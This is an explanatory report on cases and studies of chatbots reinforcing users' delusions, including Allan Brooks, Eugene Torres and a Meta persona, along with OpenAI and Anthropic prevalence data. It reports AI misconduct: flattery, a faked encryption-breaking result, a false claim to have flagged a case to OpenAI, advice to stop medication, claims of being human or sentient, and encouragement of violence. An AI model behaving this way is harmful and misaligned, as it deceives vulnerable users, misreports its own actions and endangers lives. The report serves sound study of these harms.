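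On 6 May Brooks's eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video about memorising 300 digits of pi. (Some accounts call this a school assignment.) Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms, and the conversation moved on to number theory and physics. When he said that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, considers this the point where the chatbot went from being fairly straightforward and accurate to flattering him.

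At midnight, eight hours after his question about pi, Brooks asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional. It told him he was "not even remotely crazy". When he pointed out that he hadn't finished high school, it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. It also suggested that he turn his ideas into a manifesto, according to Toronto Life. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times over the three weeks, and each time it reassured him.

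Five days in, Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence, after an imaginary butler his friends used to joke about. When he wanted proof that the theory worked, ChatGPT wrote computer programs to attack the encryption that protects payments and private messages. Its first programs were real but failed, so it faked a success. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the work for the Times, said that it mixed technical terms with looser uses of the same words. Brooks did not have the training to notice this.

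The false result implied that Brooks could break encryption, which would put the world in danger, so ChatGPT told him to warn people. It drafted the messages and advised him to call himself an "independent security researcher" on LinkedIn. Brooks wrote to security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency, and called the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The only person who replied, a mathematician at a US federal agency, asked for proof.

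ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings were so serious. When he wondered whether he had attracted the wrong kind of attention, it said that surveillance by at least one national security agency was "now probable". The transcript confirms that the chatbot supplied the explanation in his case. Gemini allegedly did much the same for Gavalas after the truck failed to appear.

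Brooks stayed in touch with four old friends during this time and sent them screenshots, which they were enthusiastic about. His best friend, Louis, told him he might be onto something, and later admitted that he had been a little jealous. But Brooks also spent an average of about 14 hours a day in the conversation. He skipped meals, slept little, neglected his job and smoked more cannabis than usual.

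Brooks was eventually bothered enough by the experts' silence to ask ChatGPT whether the whole thing had been a hallucination. "The work is sound," it answered. He then described the discovery to Gemini, which he used at work, and it put the chance that the discovery was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks confronted ChatGPT with this answer, and after a long exchange it admitted that the discovery was not real. He had given Gemini the story all at once, without three weeks of build-up. When the Times gave excerpts of the original conversation to versions of Gemini and Claude, both went along with it much as ChatGPT had.

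### What Brooks and the experts made of it afterwards

Clinicians disagree about whether Brooks was psychotic. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features" and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without psychological trouble. A therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Vasan never examined him, and the therapist met him only after he had stopped holding the belief, so both could be right about what they saw.

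The way Brooks's belief ended doesn't settle whether he was deluded, either. He held it through weeks of silence from experts but gave it up after one blunt reply from Gemini, so he may never have been deluded in the strict psychiatric sense. But he had also been assured more than 50 times that he was right, and few people get that much reassurance about a belief.

ChatGPT kept making things up after it had admitted the truth. Adler found that it told Brooks it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review and had submitted "multiple critical flags", neither of which it could do. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and still found the claim so convincing that he asked the company whether the chatbot had gained this ability. When ChatGPT made these claims, Brooks was angry and wanted somebody held responsible, and it told him that this was happening. Its earlier confession may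 also have been a case of agreeing with him, which that time happened to lead to the truth.

Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff. According to Nolan, most of their replies were generic or beside the point, and some offered advice on personalisation settings, but one employee told him that the episode showed "a critical failure in the safeguards". Adler also found that OpenAI had classifiers (programs that label a model's messages) that could detect that ChatGPT was over-validating Brooks, but had not connected them to anything that would act on the result.

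OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress, partly by encouraging breaks during long sessions. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Brooks had suicidal thoughts afterwards and now belongs to a support group for people with similar experiences.

### Eugene Torres and Thongbue Wongbandue

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, also began by using ChatGPT for ordinary tasks, in his case spreadsheets and legal advice, according to The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), a reprint of the original Times report. In May 2025 he asked it about simulation theory, the idea that the world is a computer-generated copy. ChatGPT told him that the world "was built to contain you" and that he was waking up, in a passage quoted in Longreads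 (2025). The spiral lasted about a week.

Torres asked ChatGPT how to escape and told it which drugs he took. It told him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and have "minimal interaction" with people. He did as it said and cut ties with friends and family. He also asked whether he could fly off the top of a building if he believed it completely, and ChatGPT told him he would not fall, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*.

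Gruber (2025) doubts that ChatGPT caused any of this. He argues that a man taking those drugs does not sound completely stable to begin with, and that Torres was the one who brought up the simulation. Torres and his mother say that he had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality. Gruber may be right about Torres's state of mind, since Torres was taking anti-anxiety medication. But although Torres wanted a way out of the simulation, nothing in the published exchanges suggests that he had thought of stopping his medication before ChatGPT told him to.

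eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* (2025) reports that when Torres finally challenged ChatGPT, it answered that it had lied and manipulated him. He took this seriously and no longer believed in the simulation. But according to The New York Times, he came to believe something else ChatGPT told him, that it was sentient and that he had to protect its morality. OpenAI gave the newspaper much the same statement it gave about Taylor.

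Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey, had been in cognitive decline since a stroke in 2017 and relied on Facebook for much of his social life, according to Longreads. He was not deluded in the way that Torres was. On Facebook he met "Big sis Billie", a flirtatious chatbot persona that Meta had derived from a character it developed with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. *Love, lies, and AI* (The Express Tribune, 2025) reports that Billie told him repeatedly that she was a real woman, invited him to her apartment in New York and gave him an address. In one message, the chatbot asked whether it should open the door "in a hug or a kiss".

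On 25 March 2025 he packed a suitcase and left to catch a train because the chatbot had invited him, although his daughter begged him to stay at home. He fell near Rutgers University and died three days later. The chatbot did not cause the fall, which could have happened to anyone hurrying in the dark.

Wongbandue's family shared the messages with Reuters, which put the full exchange at about a thousand words, roughly a thousandth of the length of Brooks's conversation. Wongbandue did not need weeks of persuasion because he only had to believe that the person writing to him existed, as nearly everyone else who wrote to him did. Meta declined to comment on his death and said only that the persona "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner", according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?*.

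### Who proposed the act

In every case, the chatbot is at least alleged to have confirmed something false about the world, the user or itself. In at least five cases, it also had a name and a character. Meta supplied Billie as a ready-made character, while an ordinary assistant became Lawrence, a character with a butler's name, within a few days.

The cases differ most in who proposed the act.

| Person | Chatbot and length of use | Who proposed the act | Earlier illness | Main evidence |
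| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jaswant Singh Chail | Replika, three weeks | The user, before he joined | Possibly psychotic from September 2021 | Judge's findings |
| Alex Taylor | ChatGPT, less than a month after the belief in Juliet began | The user | Bipolar disorder and a psychotic disorder | Transcripts seen by the press, his father's account |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | ChatGPT, months | No known proposal by the chatbot | History of mental health struggles | His own posts, a complaint |
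| Jonathan Gavalas | Gemini, seven weeks | The chatbot, allegedly | Not established | A complaint |
| Allan Brooks | ChatGPT, three weeks | The chatbot | None diagnosed | Full transcript |
| Eugene Torres | ChatGPT, about a week | The chatbot, after he asked how to escape | None, by his own and his mother's account | Transcript seen by the press |
| Thongbue Wongbandue | Meta's Big sis Billie, about a thousand words | The chatbot | Stroke and cognitive decline | Transcript seen by the press |

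Where a transcript confirms that the chatbot proposed the act, the act usually looked harmless on its own, such as visiting a friend or writing to a government agency. A safety filter that searches for talk of violence or self-harm would find little to block in Billie's invitation or in the emails that ChatGPT drafted for Brooks. Advice to stop medication is easier to recognise as dangerous, but ChatGPT still gave it to Torres.

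Violence is different, at least on the evidence so far. Chail and Taylor announced their plans themselves, and the chatbots responded with approval. Gavalas would be the exception if the full transcript shows that Gemini chose the target before he had mentioned any attack. His case matters more than the others because it would then show that a chatbot can originate a plan to kill people and that a user can be willing to carry it out.

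## What did chatbots say when users spoke of acting?

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the chats of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them. When these users wrote that they wanted to die, the chatbots discouraged them a little more than half the time. The chatbots encouraged users who wrote about hurting someone else about twice as often as they discouraged them.

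The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Because the logs are long and come from many users, the researchers could count how often chatbots gave a certain kind of reply, which isn't possible with the excerpts quoted in lawsuits.

### The 19 users

Jared Moore, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University, led the study. From September 2025 to January 2026, the team ran an online survey for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and invited them to upload their logs. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit group for people with such experiences. Allan Brooks helped put the researchers in touch with participants.

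The researchers left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no sign of delusions. The last exclusion is partly why delusions appear in all 19 logs.

Nine of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine discussed AI being sentient. Three felt that someone was watching them. One planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing, and one died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Only four users gave their age and sex, three men and a woman aged between 30 and 55.

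The researchers had no official diagnoses, so it isn't known how many users were deluded in the psychiatric sense. The events in the logs do have some outside support. Journalists had investigated some of them before referring the users to the study. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had been through a spiral. Moore and colleagues report that many of their own participants gave interviews that matched the logs.

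### How the researchers labelled the messages

Five of the researchers first read three complete logs and samples of others, and listed what they noticed. With guidance from a psychiatrist on the team, they settled on 28 codes, which are labels for things a user or a chatbot might write, such as a user expressing romantic interest or a chatbot discouraging violence.

The team had 28 codes to apply to nearly 400,000 messages, too many to label by hand, so it used an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores messages. The judge, a version of Google's Gemini 3, scored how well a code fitted each message on a scale from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. A score of 7 counted as a match for most codes, but the team required a 9 for the codes about suicide and violence.

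They then checked the judge on 560 messages, using ten that it had flagged and ten random ones for each code. Three people rated each message without seeing the judge's answer. The team measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.613 among the three people and 0.566 between the judge and their majority rating. So the judge agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other, but neither score is high.

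Nearly all the judge's mistakes were flagging messages that didn't fit a code. Most raters rejected 116 of the 299 messages it flagged, while it missed only 8 of the 191 that most raters thought fitted. Percentages based on its flags are therefore likely to be too high, some of them by a lot.

### Flattery, grand claims and sentience

The shortest log has 125 messages and the longest has 121,415, nearly a third of all messages in the collection. To keep the longest logs from dominating the results, the researchers calculated the main rates for each user separately and then averaged them.

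More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, according to Moore and colleagues' summary of the version published at a 2026 conference on fairness and accountability in computing. (The introduction to the earlier preprint says "more than 80%".) A message counted as sycophantic if it matched at least one of several codes, some of them very broad. One covers restating what the user has just written, which chatbots did in 36.3 per cent of messages. Another covers any praise, encouragement or reassurance. A good therapist does all of these things, and so would an assistant helping someone with a job application. The researchers did not label a set of ordinary conversations in the same way, so it is unclear whether 70 per cent is unusual.

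In 37.5 per cent of messages, the judge found that the chatbot gave the user or their ideas historic, cosmic or spiritual importance. One chatbot told a user that they had given birth to "the age of conscious emergence". The 37.5 per cent figure is among the least reliable in the study, and the true rate could be far lower. In the check, at least two of the three raters agreed with the judge on only 4 of the 13 messages it flagged, and there was no message that all three thought belonged in this category.

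The figure for sentience is much more reliable. Chatbots claimed or implied they were sentient in 21.2 per cent of messages, and raters confirmed 13 of the 14 flags they checked. Telling the user "I love you" counted as implying sentience. All 19 users wrote at some point as though the chatbot had a mind.

By the published count, 15 of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. The preprint also gives the number as 19 in one place, perhaps because 15 counts only the users who did so in at least five messages. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience, as it was on average across all the logs. That average includes long stretches about physics or inventions. Romantic messages from both sides cluster in the same conversations, so some of the increase would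 appear even if no message influenced the next.

Chatbots also endorsed delusional ideas in 29.4 per cent of their messages, compared with 15.5 per cent of users' messages, though chatbot messages tend to be longer. The same group has used a statistical model of the logs to study whether the user or the chatbot leads the other.

### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

The researchers checked the suicide and violence labels more carefully. Two of them read every user message that the judge had flagged as suicidal or violent and discussed their disagreements. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. Because they checked only flagged messages, the count would still leave out a message that hinted at suicide in words the judge did not recognise.

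They then looked at the next three messages, usually two chatbot replies with one user message in between. The table shows the share of cases in which each kind of reply appeared at least once, and how many of ten flags for that kind of reply the human raters confirmed in the earlier check.

| Chatbot's reply | After 69 suicidal messages | Flags confirmed | After 82 violent messages | Flags confirmed |
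| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 5 of 10 | 59.6% | 3 of 10 |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 7 of 10 | 16.7% | 3 of 10 |
| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 9.9% | 3 of 10 | 33.3% | 3 of 10 |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one reply can count in several rows. For example, the reply "please don't sit in that alone" both acknowledged the user's pain and discouraged self-harm. Acknowledging pain is not a failure. Moore and colleagues cite clinical research suggesting that patients can benefit from talking about suicidal thoughts, but they worry about chatbots that indulge those thoughts.

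Chatbots responded with encouragement to about 7 of the suicidal messages and about 28 of the violent ones. The preprint's text gives the rate of encouragement for violence as 17 per cent, but this is probably the discouragement rate, included there by mistake, since the preprint's chart and the published summary both give 33.3 per cent for encouragement.

One of the violent messages came from a user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend. "I will find a way to kill them," he wrote. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and, if he still wanted revenge, "do it with her beside you". It suggested delaying the killing but treated his wish to kill as reasonable. The details are so close to Alex Taylor's case that this may be his log, though the study does not name its participants.

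The figures for encouragement are less reliable than the hand-checking suggests, because the researchers hand-checked all the users' messages but not all the chatbots' replies. Raters rejected 7 of the 10 flags for encouraging violence. They agreed with one another on almost every message for that code, so the judge was plainly wrong. One of its false alarms was a passage about a game with a weapon that could not fire by accident. But the ten flags came from anywhere in the logs, and a flag just after a real threat is more likely to be right. The true rate of encouragement is probably below 33.3 per cent, but how far below can't be calculated from these numbers.

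The finding that chatbots rarely discouraged violence is more reliable, because a judge that flags too much would also overcount discouragement. The real rate of discouragement is therefore probably no higher than 16.7 per cent.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used these logs to build *DelusionEval*, a test for newer chatbots. They reviewed excerpts by hand and confirmed that chatbots had facilitated violence with four users and self-harm with five.

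The percentages come from a small number of people and may depend heavily on even fewer. Only three of the 19 users sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones. A chatbot that handled one user's repeated threats badly could account for much of the result on violence.

### Did the chatbots propose, encourage or fail to discourage?

This study is best suited to detecting encouragement. Its table covers only replies to users who had already written about suicide or violence, so most of the harmful replies approved of something the user had raised, as happened with Jaswant Singh Chail and Taylor. A few may have turned a vague wish into a definite plan, and the chatbot might have brought up the subject earlier in the conversation. The percentages don't separate these possibilities.

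Encouragement was sometimes hard to recognise. In the codebook's example of a chatbot encouraging self-harm, the chatbot tells the user that "the watchers have boxed themselves in" and promises a release. It doesn't mention suicide or death, but a user who already believes in the watchers could still understand the message as encouragement to self-harm.

It is much harder to tell from these data whether chatbots proposed suicide or violence, because the researchers used a single code for suggesting an act, encouraging it and explaining how to do it. Across all the logs, the judge flagged 106 chatbot messages for self-harm under this code and 179 for violence. Most of these messages were not among the replies in the table, so some could be unprompted proposals. But most of the flags that people checked were false alarms. One was for a mystical passage about resurrecting the dead, which may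 have had nothing to do with the user's own death. Someone would have to read each flagged message and the conversation before it to find out whether any were proposals.

The harm codes also leave out most of the acts that chatbots proposed in the press cases. The codebook's examples of messages that do not count as self-harm include one about being legally free to stop taking medication, because stopping is not clearly harmful without more context. ChatGPT's advice to Eugene Torres about his pills might not have counted either, and an invitation to a made-up apartment or a draft email to a spy agency certainly would not have.

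The researchers' short descriptions of each log give a little information about these other acts. One user, convinced they had found a way to see into the future, decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot flattered them for it. According to the summary, the user made the decision and the chatbot encouraged it. Another chatbot didn't propose an act, but gave a user a reason to take one by persuading them that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

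In the three messages after a user spoke of violence, chatbots encouraged it in 33.3 per cent of cases and discouraged it in 16.7 per cent, so at least half the time they did neither. They also did neither after at least a third of suicidal messages. Many of these users probably got sympathy instead, because chatbots often acknowledged their feelings. Sympathy may be a decent first reply to someone in despair, but it is a poor reply to someone who has just threatened to kill people unless the chatbot also objects.

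### What the researchers conclude, and what they can't know

In Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), Moore attributes the trouble to chatbots' training, not to "the evil AI". Developers train chatbots to defer to users and keep the conversation going, which makes them better assistants, but the chatbots then have no good way to slow down a conversation that is going wrong or to get an unstable user to someone who can help.

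The paper recommends that general-purpose chatbots not claim to be sentient or express romantic or platonic interest in users. Moore and colleagues also doubt that crisis hotline numbers are enough, because many participants went through repeated crises while still messaging the chatbot. They suggest that trained crisis responders could review flagged chats and join the conversation. The judge's false alarms would make this expensive, since someone would have to read a lot of harmless role-play and mysticism to find the few real emergencies.

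Harrison Dupré, in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, quotes Moore's view that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in," delusional spirals. This fairly describes what the chatbots wrote, but the study doesn't show what the users would have believed or done without them, because it has no comparison group, such as people who talked to the same chatbots just as much and came to no harm, or people who became deluded without using one. The researchers write that their results are correlations and call for research that could establish causes.

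The figures also don't show how often chatbots encourage suicidal or violent users in general. The 19 users volunteered, or let the Human Line Project pass on their logs, because they believed that a chatbot had harmed them. A person whose chatbot had talked them out of suicide would have had little reason to answer the survey, and people who still believed what the chatbot had told them would not have seen themselves as harmed. Moore told Harrison Dupré that the crisis exchanges were "edge cases" even within this group.

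Etienne Brisson, who founded the Human Line Project, said the findings matched the 350 cases people had submitted to it. The match is reassuring, but the project supplied many of the logs in the study, so his comparison is not an independent check.

The results also depend heavily on GPT-4o, which wrote 81 per cent of the messages whose model is known. For nearly half the users, the model is unknown. GPT-4o's large share doesn't prove that it was worse than its rivals, because the researchers don't know how many people used each model without trouble. GPT-5, which wrote another 11.8 per cent, also flattered users and endorsed delusions, but the researchers had too little data to tell whether it did so less than GPT-4o.

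## How many users are affected, and how many act?

Nobody knows how many people have developed a delusion with a chatbot's help, or how many of them acted on it. The largest estimate comes from OpenAI, which found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 560,000 people. The known cases number in the hundreds. Most of that gap exists because OpenAI's estimate includes users with possible signs whether or not a chatbot contributed to them.

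### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how common three kinds of distress are among weekly ChatGPT users. Raicu notes in *About chatbot psychosis* that the company's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. The last column multiplies each estimate by that number.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | People a week |
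| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Adding the rows together would give too high a total, because one person can show more than one kind of sign.

The 560,000 also includes false alarms. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 500 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the software catches 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.03 per cent of everyone else, that adds 300 people, and the total is 700 in a million, or 0.07 per cent. The total would be the same if only 100 users in a million showed signs, and the software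 caught 80 of them and wrongly flagged 0.062 per cent of the rest. The number of real cases differs by a factor of five between these examples, even though both false-alarm rates are tiny. OpenAI's post doesn't give the actual false-alarm rate.

The 560,000 figure is based on what users wrote, regardless of how ChatGPT answered, so even if it is accurate, it doesn't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. It could include a man who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and whom ChatGPT persuaded to call his doctor.

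The number of affected users could also be higher than this estimate. The 0.07 per cent refers to emergencies, and OpenAI treats an isolated delusion as a less severe sign than psychosis or mania. Someone who calmly spends three weeks on a false theory of physics might not be counted, although delusions alone are typical of the cases Morrin described. The estimate also leaves out every other company's chatbot. It covers a single week, so the total for a year would be higher unless the same people showed signs every week.

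### How common psychosis and mania are anyway

The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia affects roughly 1 in 300 people worldwide and bipolar disorder, which causes mania, roughly 1 in 200. If ChatGPT's 800 million users were typical of the world's population, about 2.7 million would have schizophrenia and 4 million bipolar disorder. OpenAI's figure of 560,000 is about a twelfth of those two groups combined.

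The comparison is rough because most people with these illnesses aren't having an acute episode in any given week, and those who are may not write to ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT's users also differ from the world's population in age and wealth. Still, 560,000 is small enough that all of them could be people who would have been ill without ChatGPT, though it could just as well include tens of thousands who would not. To find out, researchers would need to know how often similar people who don't use chatbots show the same signs.

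Nicholls and colleagues urge caution about the company figures because delusional beliefs are more common than diagnosed illness, the definitions are broad, and companies detect cases in different ways.

### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

OpenAI's estimates describe users, while *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also examines the chatbot's replies. The study analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product.

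The researchers studied "disempowerment", which they define as a user coming to hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. Transcripts seldom show any of these directly, so the researchers mostly rated potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have such an effect.

Reality distortion potential is the risk that a conversation gives the user false beliefs. In a mild case, Claude might fail to correct a mistaken statistic. In a moderate case, it endorses a questionable belief. In a severe case, it makes up information or confirms a delusion, such as the user's belief in a government plot.

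Action distortion potential means the user hands Claude decisions or actions that should reflect their own values. Asking "should I send this now?" is mild. Regularly asking Claude what to do about important matters is moderate, and leaving it to run many parts of one's life is severe. The user needn't believe anything false. In the most common pattern, Claude wrote complete scripts, often for messages to a partner or relative, and the user seemed to send them unchanged.

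A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with no bearing on any of this, such as most coding. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*, the company's summary of the study, gives these approximate rates for all conversations:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
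| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe rates are less certain than they look. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95 per cent of Opus's ratings were within one level of people's ratings. But the scale has only four levels, so Opus could rate every moderate conversation as severe and still be within one level. Moderate reality distortion is about five times as common as severe, so even occasional mistakes of this kind would inflate the severe rate a good deal.

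Much of what the researchers call reality distortion is also far from psychosis. Among the moderate and severe cases, the false belief most often concerned what another person was thinking or feeling. If Claude tells a user that an ex-boyfriend is "clearly a narcissist", the user may have been misled but isn't deluded. Other conversations resemble the press cases. In one group, Claude wrote "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" about everyday events that users took as proof of surveillance, and in another it agreed that users were prophets or gods.

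Severe reality distortion occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, almost the same as OpenAI's 0.07 per cent. The match is probably a coincidence, though Nicholls and colleagues call the rates comparable. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness over a week, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude confirmed or invented something false. One user could account for 50 of those conversations, and a user in a manic episode would account for none if Claude answered sensibly.

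The rates also depend on what people use a chatbot for. About 40 per cent of the Claude conversations involved software development, and fewer than 1 per cent of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8 per cent did. A chatbot that people use mainly for company would probably have a higher overall rate than Claude, even if its replies were no worse. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which would have 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion among them. That figure is therefore only a rough guide to any chatbot other than Claude.

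### Signs that users believed or acted

The researchers then looked for "actualized" disempowerment, or evidence that the potential had become real. For reality distortion, this meant signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted on it. They found such signs in 0.048 per cent of all conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million. About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe reality distortion potential, so roughly one in ten of these contained such a sign.

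One summary of roughly 50 instances describes users who came to believe in coordinated surveillance or vast frauds, or that dead people were alive and stalking them. These users appeared to have sent confrontational messages, ended relationships and prepared public announcements. Elsewhere the paper mentions people moving home and confronting supposed conspirators. Some lost money or got into legal trouble. Most still held their beliefs, and few expressed regret.

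Actualized action distortion appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270. These users typically sent a message that Claude had written or coached them on and then wished they hadn't. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". (The quotations are illustrative, because a model summarised the conversations to protect users' privacy. The researchers noticed during development that such summaries were not always faithful.)

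These cases show that some people regret what a chatbot helped them do, but not how common regret is among users who send such messages. The researchers used expressions of regret to identify actions that went against a user's values, so they would not have counted users who sent Claude's message and were happy with the result, or users who were unhappy but never told Claude.

Sharma and colleagues believe their actualized rates are probably too low, since many users never return to report what happened. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but the true rates could also be lower than reported, because the judge may have mistaken role-play or an ordinary family quarrel for a distortion. The judge in Moore's study of 19 users often made similar mistakes with talk of self-harm and violence.

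### Ratings and the trend over time

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had given a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs up than average in all three categories of distortion.

Ratings fell below average among users who had apparently acted on Claude's scripts or moral judgements, but stayed above average among users who had adopted a false belief. The above-average ratings are to be expected, since a person who still holds a belief has no reason to resent the chatbot that confirmed it. A company therefore can't rely on complaints or poor ratings to find the most deluded users.

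The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. The rise began around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and a change of model alone would more likely have caused a sudden jump. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models improved, fewer users may have bothered to rate ordinary mistakes, which would leave emotional conversations as a larger share of the ratings. Signs of actualized distortion also rose in the summer but fell again by the end of the period.

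### Reports from users and clinicians

Other counts begin with people who have already come to harm. The Human Line Project's 350 cases come only from people who had heard of the group. The Pulitzer Center describes a man named Jim who fell ill while talking to the chatbot Grok. Months later, after he had recovered, he came across an article about the group's founder, Etienne Brisson, while scrolling through headlines. As with Moore's survey, people who still believe their delusions are unlikely to come forward.

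*Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports an even smaller official count. The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, had received seven complaints that chatbots caused or worsened delusions or paranoia.

A larger collection, *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), covers 185 reports of mental health harm. Raters judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 (55 per cent), and nearly half of those involved a belief that the AI was conscious. The raters found that a chatbot had validated the delusion in only 50 of the 102, though some accounts may not mention what the chatbot answered. The reports can't be used to estimate how common such harm is, because nobody knows how many people used the same chatbots without harm.

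In January 2026, The New York Times published accounts from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists about patients who used chatbots. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026), a psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had seen seven patients in one year whose delusions grew after long conversations with AI. In the Star Tribune's *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?*, Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, said he had admitted a dozen people with psychosis during 2025 after they spent excessive time with chatbots. These reports are evidence that ordinary hospitals see such patients, but they can't be used to estimate a national total, because clinicians with several striking cases are the most likely to talk to a reporter.

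The American Psychological Association tried to avoid that problem by inviting a random sample of licensed US psychologists to a survey in April 2026. The association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 15 per cent said that patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. This is a share of psychologists, so it would include one who had a single such patient out of 80. Many therapists also use "distorted thinking" for everyday habits of mind such as always expecting the worst. Only 6.3 per cent of those invited completed the survey, so the random invitations did little to ensure a representative result.

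### From belief to act

None of these counts gives the share of people with an AI-associated delusion who act on it. Sharma and colleagues come closest, but their 0.048 per cent figure combines users who acted with users who only wrote that the puzzle pieces were fitting together.

The acts they found mostly involved writing to someone or breaking off contact. These may be the most common acts, but they are also the easiest to find in a chat log. A user who wants to confront a sister by email may ask Claude for a draft, but a user can stop taking medication without telling anyone. The screening step also excluded conversations where the user showed malicious intent, so some plans for violence probably never reached the judge.

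In the Times survey, a forensic psychiatrist at UC Davis Health in Sacramento reported having evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges over the previous year. In two of them, chatbot use had intensified delusional thinking before the crime. Two in 30 is a striking share, but it comes from one psychiatrist's caseload, and courts tend to order such evaluations when they already suspect mental illness. Because the count includes only people charged with violent crimes, it also can't be used to estimate how many deluded users become violent.

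Lawsuits and news stories have the same limitation. Chung et al. (2026) found that media reports of psychiatric harm from AI concentrate on severe outcomes, particularly suicides among young people. Dividing the 33 suits in the San Francisco proceeding by the 560,000 users in OpenAI's figure wouldn't give a meaningful rate, because the suits cover several years and include people who weren't deluded, while the 560,000 covers one week and includes people who were ill for other reasons.

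The evidence about which users act is slightly better. Among Claude conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, signs that the user had adopted a belief or acted were more common when the user was strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. Attachment might make people more willing to do what a chatbot suggests, but people who already want someone else to make their decisions may also be more likely to grow attached. A study of single conversations can't show which came first.

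## How do a user and a chatbot strengthen a false belief together?

A user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot agrees. The user, now a little surer, writes something bolder, and the chatbot agrees with that too. After enough exchanges, the user may be certain of something they would have dismissed at the start.

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) call this loop bidirectional belief amplification and argue that it needs both the user and the chatbot to contribute. People give extra weight to information that fits what they already think, reason their way towards comforting conclusions, and treat anything that talks fluently as a kind of person. Chatbots tend to agree, and they adapt their replies to what has already been said in the conversation. A suspicious person would meet some resistance from a blunt friend, and a sycophantic chatbot does little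 harm to someone asking for a recipe.

The loop could affect anyone, but Dohnány and colleagues expect it to be worse for some people. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on very little evidence. Socially anxious people may prefer a chatbot because it can't reject them, and then have fewer chances to hear what others think of the belief.

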